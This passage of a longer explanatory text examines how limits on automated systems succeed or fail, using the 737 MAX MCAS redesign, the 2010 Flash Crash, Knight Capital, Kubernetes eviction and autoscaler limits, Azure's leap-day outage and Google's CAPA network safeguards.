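The pilots could move the stabiliser back with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but doing so allowed MCAS to activate again. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), releasing a switch reset MCAS, even after a brief press. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. It moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of how far the stabiliser had already moved.

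Suppose the range is exactly 5 degrees, every activation uses the full limit, and the pilots remove the same amount after each one. The table shows which activation drives the stabiliser to the stop.

| Pilots' correction after each activation | Limit of 0.6 degrees | Limit of 2.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none (a brief press) | 9th | 2nd |
| 0.5 degrees | 45th | 3rd |
| 2 degrees | Never | 6th |
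| The full movement | Never | Never |

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full activation took a little over nine seconds. Two full activations took about 24 seconds, including the brief press and five-second wait between them.

The Lion Air flight followed the pattern in the table. Citing flight recorder data, Gates reports that the captain countered MCAS through 21 cycles and then handed control to the first officer. MCAS pushed the nose down two or three more times, and the first officer responded with only two short presses. The captain then pulled hard on the column, but it was too late. The column moves the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabiliser, and the FAA found that the elevator alone could not counter such a large stabiliser movement.

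Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight controls engineer, told Gates that because MCAS reset after each use, "it effectively has unlimited authority".

### Why Boeing's safety analysis missed the danger

Each 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one on each flight. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor. The two sensors' readings differed by about 20 degrees even while the aircraft was taxiing, so comparing them before take-off would have exposed the fault.

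Engineers told Gates that the original safety analysis gave the limit as 0.6 degrees and did not account for the reset. The analysis therefore understated how large an activation could be and how many could follow. FAA engineers said they had not known of the higher limit. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed regulators of the final design many times, and it said Gates's account contained "significant mischaracterizations".

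Some people at Boeing had noticed the repetition. In June 2016, a test pilot reported that MCAS was countering his trim inputs. One engineer wrote that a pilot fighting it could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not consider this a safety problem. A review meeting that month also discussed a false sensor reading and concluded that Boeing did not need to redesign MCAS for it, according to internal emails described by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

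Boeing relied on the pilots to stop a faulty activation. It assumed that they would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a known fault in which the stabiliser keeps moving by itself, and respond within four seconds. In that time MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees. But one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds in a test, long enough for a full activation.

Switches in the cockpit could turn off the stabiliser's electric motor, which also stopped MCAS. The crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight used them and landed safely, so an override could work if the crew recognised the problem. It was hard to recognise because the stabiliser stopped moving whenever the pilots trimmed, so it didn't look like a runaway stabiliser, and because the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and caused false speed and altitude readings. Boeing had also not mentioned MCAS in the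 flight manuals.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for its KC-46 military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots deactivate it by pulling back on the column.

### How Boeing redesigned MCAS

The new software compares the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. On the Lion Air flight, the sensors differed by 20 degrees, nearly four times this threshold.

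The redesign also limits the effect of a false reading that passes the comparison. MCAS may activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. If the pilots trim during the activation, MCAS pauses. It may then resume, but its total trim for the event cannot exceed the limit for one activation, which is at most 2.5 degrees. MCAS can reset only when the angle of attack falls well below the threshold.

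A faulty reading that rose and fell repeatedly could still count as several events, so the software also measures how far the stabiliser has moved from its position at the first activation. If it moves a set distance, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose this distance so that the pilots can always hold the aircraft level with the column alone, without finding a switch or completing a checklist. The FAA does not expect flights to reach this limit, given the other changes.

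The computer sets a new starting point for that measurement after the autopilot has been on for a full minute, or after five consecutive minutes of manual flight below the threshold. Pressing a trim switch no longer changes the starting point. The aircraft must therefore spend some time in a safe state before MCAS regains its full allowance.

To guard against a computer fault, each of the aircraft's two flight control computers now also checks the other's stabiliser commands against its own calculation. If the commands and the calculation disagree for a total of one second, the checking computer blocks the other's commands.

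*FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, an analysis by the aviation news site Leeham News, points out that little of MCAS had to change to make a false activation harmless. The evidence for the whole redesign comes mainly from Boeing's simulator and flight tests, which the FAA reviewed alongside about 50 hours of its own testing and other analysis. The FAA had also certified the original design, but this time it made all the compliance decisions itself instead of delegating some to Boeing.

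### The order behind the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down about 4%, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their account that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

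The order had a fixed total, but nothing limited how much of it the algorithm could sell in a quarter of an hour, and the whole order was sold in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

The 9% rule is meant to keep a large seller from swamping the market, but it lets the algorithm sell more whenever others trade more, even if they are only passing the same contracts among themselves. If others trade 20,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If they double their volume to 40,000 by reselling contracts to each other, the algorithm sells 3,600, even though no new buyers want to hold them.

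High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did something similar on 6 May. They keep their holdings small, so they soon resell what they buy. The regulators found that in the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Under the 9% rule, that volume alone would let the algorithm sell another 2,430 contracts.

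The algorithm's own sales can also feed the loop. Let B be the volume that others would trade anyway in a minute, and let each contract the algorithm sells lead to m trades in total, including its own sale. If s(t) is the number it sells in minute t, then

s(t+1) = 0.09 × (B + m·s(t)).

Sales settle at 0.09·B / (1 − 0.09·m) if m is below about 11, and keep growing if m is higher. The results below use B = 20,000.

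| Trades for each contract sold | Sales per minute once they settle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,978 |
| 5 | 3,273 |
| 10 | 18,000 |
| 12 | They never settle, and grow by more than 8% a minute |

The values of m are invented, and real traders would not keep reselling at a constant rate. But an absolute cap, such as 1,500 contracts a minute, would break the loop whatever the value of m.

Volume was also a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. By the regulators' count, the offers to buy waiting in the E-mini market fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level and enough for roughly 1,070 contracts. The algorithm sold an average of 2,700 contracts a minute between 2:32 and 2:45. New offers kept arriving, but a limit tied to the offers already waiting would have slowed the algorithm as those ran out.

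### How much did the order matter?

The regulators concluded that the order set off the crash in an already nervous market, and that the algorithm's response to rising volume made it worse. CME Group, which runs the E-mini market and had its own reputation to protect, replied that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and that the company behind it sold more than half of the contracts while prices were rising again. The regulators' own figures are consistent with this. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, then sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, when volume was even higher.

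Economists have disputed the order's importance on other grounds. Albert Kyle and Anna Obizhaeva estimated in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (2023) that a sale of this size should normally lower the price by less than 1%, but the actual fall was about 5%. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019) that the trading which normally keeps futures and share prices in line broke down shortly before the steepest fall. The E-mini market then had to absorb more of the selling by itself.

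US authorities later also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to illegal trading, but by the CFTC's account he had switched off his order-placing program at 2:40, just before the steepest fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined more detailed order data in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016). They rejected his trading as the main cause and again blamed market conditions combined with the large sale.

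The order probably contributed, but it would not have caused such a fall in a calm market. A cap of 15,000 contracts an hour, about the pace of the company's earlier sale, would have stopped the algorithm at around 2:38, three minutes before the steepest fall began, but nobody can say whether that would have prevented the crash. Of the three causes, the order best fits a person's command carried out with too wide a reach, because the algorithm followed settings that a person had chosen.

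### A five-second pause and the price bands that followed

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, because the next trades could have pushed the price down too far at once. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The regulators reported that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but no one can tell how soon the price would have recovered without it.

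The pause covered only the futures market. Many individual shares kept falling because the firms that normally offer to buy them had withdrawn. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels, some at a cent and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled these trades.

In 2013 US exchanges began to introduce price bands under a plan called Limit Up–Limit Down. For most large companies' shares, trades during most of the day must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes, which would make trades at a cent impossible. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

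In *Prices and Price Limits* (2016), Jonathan Brogaard and Kevin Roshak used the gradual introduction of the bands to study their effect, and found that extreme price moves became rarer and smaller. But on 24 August 2015, when markets opened sharply lower, the bands caused 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. The pauses made it harder for traders to keep the prices of these funds, which hold baskets of shares, in line with the value of those shares. The exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause.

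The bands also move with the price. A share that falls by 4% every five minutes never leaves a 5% band, but it loses 39% of its value in an hour. A separate rule limits the market's total fall, measured by the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. Trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the index falls by 7%, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020. On 16 March the index still closed 12% down, so the pause gave traders time without preventing a fall that many of them thought justified. (China abandoned a similar rule after four days in January 2016.)

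### How to limit the total

Any limit on a total needs a baseline that the automation must not be able to change. If the imagined scheduler may switch off 5% of the running servers each hour, each hour's limit is calculated from a smaller fleet, and only 29% of the servers are left after a day. The limit should be set relative to a fixed fleet size or the capacity that the service needs. The 9% rule had the same weakness, because the algorithm's own sales could raise the volume that set its next allowance.

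If the cap is 120 switch-offs per clock hour, the scheduler could switch off 120 servers at 6:59 and another 120 at 7:00. A rolling window prevents this by always counting the previous 60 minutes. An hourly limit still allows slow damage, which Google has seen with rate-limited automation in its data centres, so the scheduler also needs its daily cap and its floor.

Software that takes actions should not be the only system that counts them. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its order router split each customer order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had traded the full amount. According to the SEC, engineers had years earlier moved the function that counted completed trades, and a faulty update then reactivated an old routine that no longer received the count. The routine kept sending small orders, and 212 customer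 orders led to more than four million trades. A separate check on the firm's total holdings could have stopped the router without having to detect the bug.

Engineers also have to decide whether opposite actions cancel out when counted towards a limit. The distance limit in the new MCAS measures net movement, so nose-up corrections restore some of the allowance. The scheduler's daily cap counts every switch-off, even if it is later reversed, so it also stops rapid switching back and forth, which a net limit would allow.

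A system can reach a limit on the total when it still needs to act. An aircraft can fly safely with MCAS disabled, but a fund that has to stop selling remains exposed to a falling market. The scheduler's limit should block only further switch-offs, so that the scheduler can still turn servers back on.

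## How are limits on data-centre automation built, and do they work?

A data centre runs many automated programs at once, and a limit inside one of them does not restrict the others. Engineers therefore also build limits into the shared software through which those programs act. The limits in Kubernetes, an open-source system for managing clusters of servers, are public. Google's CAPA, short for "containment and prevention architecture", controls changes to the company's data-centre networks. Google's engineers have published five years of outage figures, which give outsiders some basis for judging CAPA.

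### How fast Kubernetes gives up on a server

Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods, on servers called nodes. Nodes send regular heartbeats to the control plane. When a node's heartbeats stop, the node controller evicts its pods, removing them from the node so that other controllers can start replacements elsewhere. This restores the service if the node has failed, but if only the heartbeats have failed, the controller removes working programs, much as Reddit's autoscaler terminated working servers that had disappeared from its list.

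In Kubernetes version 1.36, from April 2026, the controller marks a node unhealthy after 50 seconds of silence, according to the reference page *kube-controller-manager*. It then waits five minutes before the first eviction, according to *Nodes*, another page of the manual. After that it normally clears at most one node every ten seconds. Operators can change these defaults.

The rate also depends on how much of a zone looks unhealthy at the same time.

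| Unhealthy nodes in a zone | Evictions in that zone |
|---|---|
| Less than 55% | One node every 10 seconds |
| 55% or more (and at least three nodes), but not all | One node every 100 seconds, or none if the zone has 50 nodes or fewer |
| All, while another zone still has healthy nodes | One node every 10 seconds |
| All nodes in every zone | None |

When every node in the cluster looks dead, the controller treats this as a failure of its own connection to them. It handles the loss of a single zone differently because companies spread their nodes over several zones so that work can move when one goes down.

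Suppose the imagined company runs each of its three buildings as a zone of 400 nodes, and 20 nodes in one building stop responding at the same moment. The last eviction starts nine minutes later, after 50 seconds, plus five minutes, plus 19 intervals of ten seconds.

| Silent nodes, out of 400 | Time until the last eviction starts |
|---|---|
| 20 | 9 minutes |
| 200 | 39 minutes |
| 240 | 6 hours 44 minutes |
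| 400 | 1 hour 12 minutes |

The slowdown gives staff most of a working day to notice if the heartbeats are wrong, but if the 240 nodes have really failed, some of their work waits that long unless staff step in. The slowdown doesn't apply to a false alarm on 200 nodes, which is below the threshold, or to one on all 400, which is exempt. In both cases Kubernetes would clear working nodes at the full rate. Heartbeats alone are not enough to distinguish a building without power from one that has only lost its link to the control plane.

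The Kubernetes scheduler also protects against overload by placing a pod on a node only if the node has room for the resources the pod requests. Evicted pods therefore wait when the other buildings are full. Meanwhile, though, users' traffic goes to whichever pods are still running.

### What a disruption budget covers

A disruption budget lets an application's owner set how many of its pods must stay available. Kubernetes refuses any eviction request that would leave fewer. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* gives an example with three nodes, each running one pod of an application that needs at least two. An administrator who wants to restart the nodes must first drain each one by moving its pods away.

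1. Draining node 1 evicts its pod, and a replacement begins to start on node 2.
2. Until the replacement is ready, only two pods are available, so Kubernetes refuses every further eviction.
3. Once it is ready, the administrator drains node 2, which now holds two pods. Kubernetes evicts one and refuses to evict the other.
4. If node 3 has no room for another replacement, the drain stays blocked until the administrator adds a node.

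The budget works without anyone having to calculate how fast restarts may go. Evictions slow automatically when pods take a long time to start, and stop when the cluster runs out of room.

But the budget limits only the evictions that a tool requests through the proper interface. Several other kinds of disruption remain outside it:

- Hardware failures, system crashes, lost network connections and virtual machines that someone deletes by mistake all use up the budget, but Kubernetes cannot refuse them.
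- A person or program that deletes pods directly, or deletes the deployment (the record of how many pods should run), bypasses the budget.
- An application's own rolling upgrade counts against the budget but follows separate limits.

A Kubernetes disruption budget limits how many copies of an application can be taken down at once, but it can only block removals requested through the eviction interface. The Kubernetes documentation therefore advises companies to choose tools that use that interface. Reddit's autoscaler terminated whole machines, so a budget would have counted the losses without preventing them.

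A budget can also block necessary work. By default, a drain waits for an application's unhealthy pods to recover, which may never happen if the program is broken. The Kubernetes project recommends a setting that lets operators evict such pods anyway.

### How Kubernetes limits its autoscaler

The Kubernetes autoscaler compares a measured load with a target every 15 seconds. To set the number of pods, it multiplies the current number by the measured load, divides by the target, and rounds up. Ten pods running at 90% with a target of 60% become 15. The autoscaler makes no change for differences of up to 10%, and since version 1.35 operators can set this tolerance for each autoscaler.

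Adding pods is nearly unrestricted, because a shortage hurts users at once. By default, the autoscaler may double the number of pods every 15 seconds, or add four if that is more. Before it removes any, it uses the highest number it calculated over the past five minutes, so a brief dip in load has no effect.

If a false low reading lasts longer than five minutes, the default settings allow the autoscaler to remove every pod above the minimum in one step, according to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*. Suppose a service has 800 pods and a minimum of 100, and its load reading wrongly falls to almost zero. The table shows how long the autoscaler then takes to remove the other 700 pods under different rate limits.

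| Rate limit on removals | Time to fall from 800 pods to 100, after the five-minute wait |
|---|---|
| None (the default) | One step |
| 10% of the current pods per minute | About 20 minutes |
| 5 pods per minute | 2 hours 20 minutes |

Like the imagined scheduler's 5% rule, the percentage limit applies to a shrinking baseline, but here it also speeds up the early losses, and more than half the pods are gone after seven minutes. If an operator sets both limits, the autoscaler applies the looser one unless the operator also changes a setting to select the tighter. Rate limits can cover a period of at most 30 minutes, so operators cannot use them to set a daily cap, and only the minimum pod count limits damage that builds up slowly.

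The autoscaler handles missing data more cautiously than false data. If the target load is 60% and five of ten pods report 30% while the other five report nothing, the five available readings alone would halve the service. Before it removes pods, the autoscaler counts each missing reading as 60%, which raises the average to 45% and shrinks the service only to eight pods. This safeguard would not apply if the other five pods had reported a false zero.

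Operators sometimes need to slow growth as well. Kubernetes' *KEP-853*, the design proposal for these speed limits, describes a data-processing service that should ignore short spikes in its queue. Its autoscaler uses the smallest recommendation from the past five minutes and adds at most 20 pods a minute.

### Azure's leap-day outage

In 2012, a limit similar to the Kubernetes zone threshold stopped automatic repair at Microsoft's cloud service, then called Windows Azure. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) describes clusters of about 1,000 servers, each with its own controller. When a new virtual machine started, a small program inside it created a security certificate valid for one year, calculating the expiry date by adding one to the year. On 29 February 2012 this gave 29 February 2013, which does not exist, so the program failed and stopped.

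Automation on the server waited 25 minutes for a signal from the new virtual machine, then restarted it and tried again. After three failures, it marked the server's hardware as faulty. The cluster's controller responded as it would to a real hardware fault, by moving the server's virtual machines to other servers. Each virtual machine had to start afresh there, which triggered the same bug and caused its new server to be marked as faulty too.

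Suppose ten servers in a cluster of 1,000 fail in this way. Each hosts eight virtual machines, and the controller moves each machine to a different server. After another 75 minutes, those 80 servers look faulty too. Each now hosts its original eight machines and the one that arrived, so the controller moves 720 machines, again to different servers. After a further 75 minutes, 810 servers are out of use.

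The controller had a limit on the number of servers it could treat as faulty, which kept Azure's real clusters from reaching that stage. When a cluster reached the limit, the controller stopped automatic repair and software updates and left the cluster to its operators. Clusters that were installing an update, and so starting many new machines, reached the limit at 5:15 p.m. Pacific time on 28 February, 75 minutes after the date changed in universal time. The alarms also alerted the staff, who found the bug at 6:38 p.m. Most applications with several virtual machines stayed available, with less capacity.

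The threshold worked even though the software misdiagnosed the failures. Microsoft did not publish the threshold's value. The threshold could not take effect for 75 minutes because it counted only servers that automation had already stopped trying to repair. Microsoft later promised to detect such failures sooner.

Engineers then caused a second outage while repairing the first. Seven clusters had just begun the update, so the engineers decided to return them to older software with the date bug fixed. Azure normally updates servers in groups over many hours, so that each application keeps some machines running. This time the engineers updated every server in the seven clusters at once, in what Microsoft calls a "blast" update. Their package contained a network component that was incompatible with the older software. They had tested the package on one server, but had not checked whether that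 server's virtual machines could reach the network.

At 2:47 a.m. every virtual machine in the seven clusters lost its connection, including those the date bug had not affected. The clusters were mostly working again by 8:00 a.m., but repairs to damaged servers took until early the next morning. Routine automation caused the first outage by acting on a wrong diagnosis, and engineers caused the second with a command that reached too many machines. The usual staged update would have limited the second outage, but the engineers were able to skip the staging.

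### A gate in front of Google's networks

Google built CAPA so that nobody can bypass the limits. Liu and colleagues divide the systems that run a data-centre network into three layers. The production layer is the switches and the software that controls their routes. The workflow layer is the programs that plan capacity, order repairs and install updates. Between them is the regulation layer, a small number of services through which workflows must request changes to switches. Only these services may change the production layer's settings.

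Google applies its strictest rules only to the production layer, so workflows can be global, complicated and occasionally wrong. With a few exceptions, software in the production layer may not depend on services outside its own data-centre network, so that it can restart without them after a disaster.

Before most operations, CAPA requires a drain, which moves traffic away from the equipment the operation will change. One such operation is expanding capacity at the edge of a data centre, where Google splits the connections into four parts, each with its own power, cooling and control software.

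1. The workflow asks the regulation layer to drain one of the four parts.
2. The regulation layer checks that this workflow has permission and that the rate limits across Google's networks leave room for the drain.
3. It checks the network's health and how much capacity would remain.
4. It drains the part in small steps while it repeats the health checks. If a check fails before the drain is complete, it can reverse the steps taken so far.
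5. The workflow sends the new configuration, which the regulation layer rejects if the part is still carrying traffic.
6. The workflow asks for traffic to return, and begins again with the next part.

Draining protects users from faults in the new configuration and unexpected side effects of the operation, including those a reviewer would miss, because the affected equipment carries no traffic.

### Spare bandwidth as a semaphore

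Programmers use a semaphore, a kind of counter, to limit how many processes can use a resource at the same time. CAPA limits the use of spare bandwidth in the same way. Most sections of Google's data-centre networks have four independent parts, and three can carry the traffic. The regulation layer therefore allows one part to be out of service, and a workflow that would drain another has to wait.

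CAPA also accounts for breakdowns. If one of the four parts fails on its own, the section has no spare bandwidth, and CAPA blocks all planned work there until someone repairs the part. A rate limit on operations would not account for the breakdown and would let the next drain proceed. The capacity floor also speeds up safe work, because operations on different sections can run at the same time without a schedule that lists every permitted combination.

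CAPA handles the drain requests in each data-centre network one at a time, and each drain either succeeds or waits, so two workflows cannot both claim the same spare part. The software behind Amazon's DynamoDB outage did not link its check to its action in this way.

Google recovers some of the cost of the spare quarter by letting customers send low-priority traffic over the spare links when no operation is under way. Some customers complain when a drain causes the network to drop a small part of that traffic.

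### Rate limits at every level

The semaphore protects one network at a time, so a mistake could affect a section in each of Google's networks without breaking the semaphore's rule. CAPA therefore also limits how many operations run at once across the company. The networks form a hierarchy, from small groups of switches to data-centre networks, zones, regions and the world. An operation may start only if it satisfies the limits at every level that contains its target.

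One such rule lets Google work on at most N networks at a time and requires 15 minutes between operations on the four parts of a network's edge. This means at most N networks can lose a quarter of their edge capacity within any 15 minutes. If Google had 100 networks and set N to 2, changing all of them would take about 50 hours.

Stricter rules would soon stop the business. Each data-centre network needs a hardware repair every 35 minutes on average, so if a company with 100 networks allowed only one repair at a time worldwide, technicians would have to finish one every 21 seconds. Engineering and operations teams set the limits together for each type of work. CAPA does not remove the conflict between safety and speed, but it lets the company balance the two in one place and change that balance without rewriting every workflow.

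### Routes that survive the loss of their controller

Data centres exchange routes with Google's wide-area network through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce the addresses they can reach. These announcements have to cross the boundaries that CAPA otherwise closes, and they can spread a mistake quickly. By default, a router that misses three regular messages from its neighbour also assumes the neighbour has failed and withdraws the routes, so a fault in the control software can take working links out of use.

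Google added a second set of routes that rarely change. When the BGP routes disappear, traffic falls back on the fixed ones, which may be longer but do not need a working controller. This is a way to fail static, and it would have reduced the damage in June 2019, when Google's links still worked but the software controlling them had stopped.

A bug in load-balancing software later produced invalid traffic reports, which indirectly caused a data centre to stop announcing some of its addresses to the wide-area network. Traffic would normally have been lost, but the fixed routes kept it flowing.

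### A faulty model of every network

Google stores the intended state of its networks in a model. Automation continuously compares each network with the model and changes the equipment wherever they differ. In one incident, a bug in the modelling system altered the models of all the data-centre networks worldwide. The automation could not detect that the new models were wrong, so it began a huge number of operations to reconfigure every switch that carried users' traffic.

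The regulation layer accepted only as many operations as the rate limits allowed and queued the rest. CAPA raised an alarm about the unusual backlog. The few operations that started caused no congestion, because each had to drain its equipment first, and Google had no outage.

Ordinary automation acted on a wrong input and could have caused damage as widely as the faulty configuration that took Google Compute Engine offline in 2016. This time the limits delayed the damage and created a clear signal, because a long queue of operations is abnormal even while every network is healthy.

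Drains and the capacity floor have each caught errors too. In one case, a bug made a workflow select switches in several blocks for removal instead of one. CAPA rejected the removal because some of the switches were still carrying traffic. In another, a workflow misread a database and skipped some switches when it distributed new settings. A later software update crashed those switches, and CAPA stopped the update when the remaining bandwidth fell below the floor.

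Liu and colleagues cannot count every outage that the limits prevented, since it is hard to define an outage that did not happen. The incidents show that the limits can stop real errors, but Google chose which successes to describe.

### Did outages fall because of CAPA?

The engineers also reviewed every outage from 2018 to 2022 that a management operation triggered. They counted an event as an outage if a data-centre network lost at least 5% of test packets for at least five minutes. For each outage, they judged whether CAPA's current mechanisms had prevented or reduced the harm, or would have.

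| Mechanism | Share of outages it could prevent or reduce |
|---|---|
| Rate limits, monitoring and automatic stops | 74% |
| Protected bandwidth | 47% |
| Fixed fallback routes | 21% |
| Separation of failure domains | 11% |
| At least one of these | 84% |
| None | 16% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because several mechanisms could help with the same outage. The paper does not give the number of outages, but the smallest number that produces all six percentages is 19, of which 16 were preventable or reducible. If there were 19, a different judgement about one outage would change the 84% by about five percentage points.

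The people who built CAPA made these judgements with hindsight. Google does require engineers to recreate the conditions of an outage in a test system and confirm that a new safeguard works. But many safeguards exist because of the outages in the sample, and the test covers an outage that the engineers already understand, which may differ from the next fault.

The engineers also measured how often such outages happened. The figures in the table are relative to 2018 and adjusted for the number of switches.

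| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1.00 | 2.36 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Total duration | 1.00 | 5.96 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

From 2018 to 2022, incidents fell by 73% and their duration by 82%. An outage that affects ten networks counts as ten incidents, so the incident count depends on both how many faults occurred and how far they spread. The 2019 spike came largely from a single outage, which accounts for 73% of the total duration.

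Google did not compute the reductions from that peak, which would have made CAPA look better. The timing is still hard to interpret. Nearly all of the improvement came between 2019 and 2020, and both measures rose again from 2021 to 2022. Google introduced CAPA's features over several years, but the paper does not date them, so readers cannot check whether outages fell when a particular safeguard was introduced. An unusually bad year is also likely to be followed by a better one even if nothing changes.

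Adjusting the incident rate for network size can also show an improvement that users do not see. If a company has ten incidents a year both before and after doubling its number of switches, its adjusted rate halves. Google justifies the adjustment by arguing that the number of operations grows with the network. That is reasonable if the risk per operation stays the same, but some faults, such as a bug in a global model, do not become more frequent as a company adds switches.

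Google had no control group, because its customers would not accept an experiment in which some networks lacked protection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their figures cannot establish causation, but they attribute most of the improvement to CAPA because it was Google's only investment in protection against faulty operations. The yearly figures cover only outages from operations, which fell by 73%, so they do not allow even a rough comparison with outages from other causes, such as cut cables. If those had stayed level, better hardware or general improvements would be a less likely explanation for the fall.

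The evidence therefore supports the claim that CAPA prevents some serious outages, and the incidents show how it does so. The evidence does not show how much of the 73% is due to CAPA, or how much each safeguard contributed.

### Where Google's limits fall short

Some form of rate limiting was already in place during most of the outages, which is a reason for caution about the 74% in the first row. Rate limits without a capacity floor still let operations degrade a network step by step until it failed. Google calls these "slow wrecks". In one, a new kind of configuration change required switches to restart, but the switches did not signal this. As the change gradually spread, more switches became unhealthy. The control software misclassified their lack of response as a connection problem and stopped updating routes, and engineers had to find an emergency override to restart the switches.

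Monitoring can fail together with the equipment it monitors. In another outage, a planning error assigned new server racks to the wrong data centre. One workflow deleted existing switches from the model and was due to add them back with new locations. Before it did, a second workflow detected that they were missing and took many working switches out of service. The monitoring system then removed its own test programs from the servers behind those switches, so it detected no packet loss. Rate limits with health checks would therefore have let the operation continue, but a rule that switches must first be drained of traffic would have stopped it, because that check does not depend on the test programs.

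A capacity floor also depends on an accurate estimate of capacity. Suppose two links can carry 100 and 400 gigabits a second. Together they can carry 500 if the network divides traffic in proportion to their speeds. If it divides traffic equally, the slower link is full when the total reaches 200. After a mismatch between software settings, some of Google's switches began to divide traffic equally over links of different speeds. CAPA's calculation did not account for this, and workflows continued to spread the settings until the network was congested. Google has since corrected the calculation.

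The safeguards can also have bugs. One fault in the drain mechanism withdrew routes before the traffic had moved elsewhere, and a network lost packets for seven minutes. Rate limits kept the fault from affecting more networks at once. CAPA also cannot yet automatically reverse a drain it has reported as complete, or undo the operation that follows.

If a workflow requests two drains at once and each has to wait for the other, it blocks itself and every workflow behind it until a person intervenes. Software rules also do not constrain people working on the equipment. During one expansion, technicians unplugged cables that were still carrying traffic.

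Google deliberately sets no rate limit on the control software that reroutes traffic when a link breaks. The software has to calculate new routes and send them to the switches immediately, or packets are lost. The same speed lets a faulty route spread through a network, which has caused outages. Google considered slowing these updates but decided against it as long as such faults stay rare and do not spread beyond a single data-centre network, so it limits the scope of the automation instead.

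### Checking controllers before they run

CAPA stops a harmful operation when a workflow attempts it. Engineers can also look for harmful combinations of controllers in advance. *Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2023), which shares an author with the CAPA paper, describes a way to do this for Kubernetes and tests it on failures that users had reported. It uses model checking, in which software explores every possible order of events. Amazon's engineers used a formal model in a similar way after the DynamoDB outage.

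The Kivi team collected 16 failures in which controllers interacted badly with each other, with outside events or with their own settings. In one, two rules for placing pods conflicted. The cluster had two nodes in one zone and one in another, and its owner wanted six pods. One rule let pod counts differ by at most one between any two nodes, and the other set the same limit between zones. With five pods placed, the nodes held 2, 1 and 2, so the zones held 3 and 2. The table shows why placing the sixth pod on any node would have broken a rule.

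| Place for the sixth pod | Pods per node | Pods per zone | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 4 and 2 | Both |
| Node 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 4 and 2 | Zones |
| Node 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 3 and 3 | Nodes |

Each rule makes sense alone, and both would work if the zones had equal numbers of nodes, so an engineer who tested them on such a cluster would have found nothing wrong.

In another failure, two controllers kept undoing each other's work. The scheduler was configured to favour a certain type of node and to treat an even spread of pods as desirable but optional. A second program, the descheduler, enforced the even spread by evicting pods that violated it. Kubernetes created replacements, the scheduler put them back in the same places, and the descheduler evicted them again. A rate limit would only slow this cycle. A cumulative limit on evictions would stop it, but the owner would still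 have to correct the settings.

An engineer gives Kivi the cluster's settings, the events to consider and a property that should hold, such as a service never having fewer than three pods. Kivi simulates the main logic of six Kubernetes controllers and searches for a sequence of events that violates the property. Because the number of possible sequences grows enormously with the size of the cluster, Kivi starts with a very small cluster and enlarges it step by step. The team hypothesises that a fault that can occur in a large cluster can also occur in a small one.

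Their tests on eight cases support this. No fault needed more than three nodes and six pods to appear. Kivi checked most cases within 100 seconds and all of them within 25 minutes. A search without the gradual enlargement ran for more than 10,000 seconds, even on clusters of 50 nodes or fewer. Kivi found the known faults, raised no false alarms on correct settings, and found two new problems in the code of a Kubernetes controller.

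The eight cases are a small sample, and the team chose them. Kivi also checks a simplified model, so it can miss bugs in the actual program. If it finds no fault up to a certain cluster size, that is good evidence, but not proof, that larger clusters are safe. Some limits would be hard to find this way. For example, the Kubernetes rule that slows evictions applies only in zones with more than 50 nodes, so a check that stops at a handful of nodes would never reach it.

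Controllers also change after engineers have checked them. Kubernetes 1.36 turned on a group of trial features, called StaleControllerConsistency, by default for four controllers that manage pods. Judging by the name, these features appear to be a built-in safeguard to stop the controllers from acting on out-of-date information, which was one of the causes of the DynamoDB outage.

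## How can a learning controller be kept inside a safe region?

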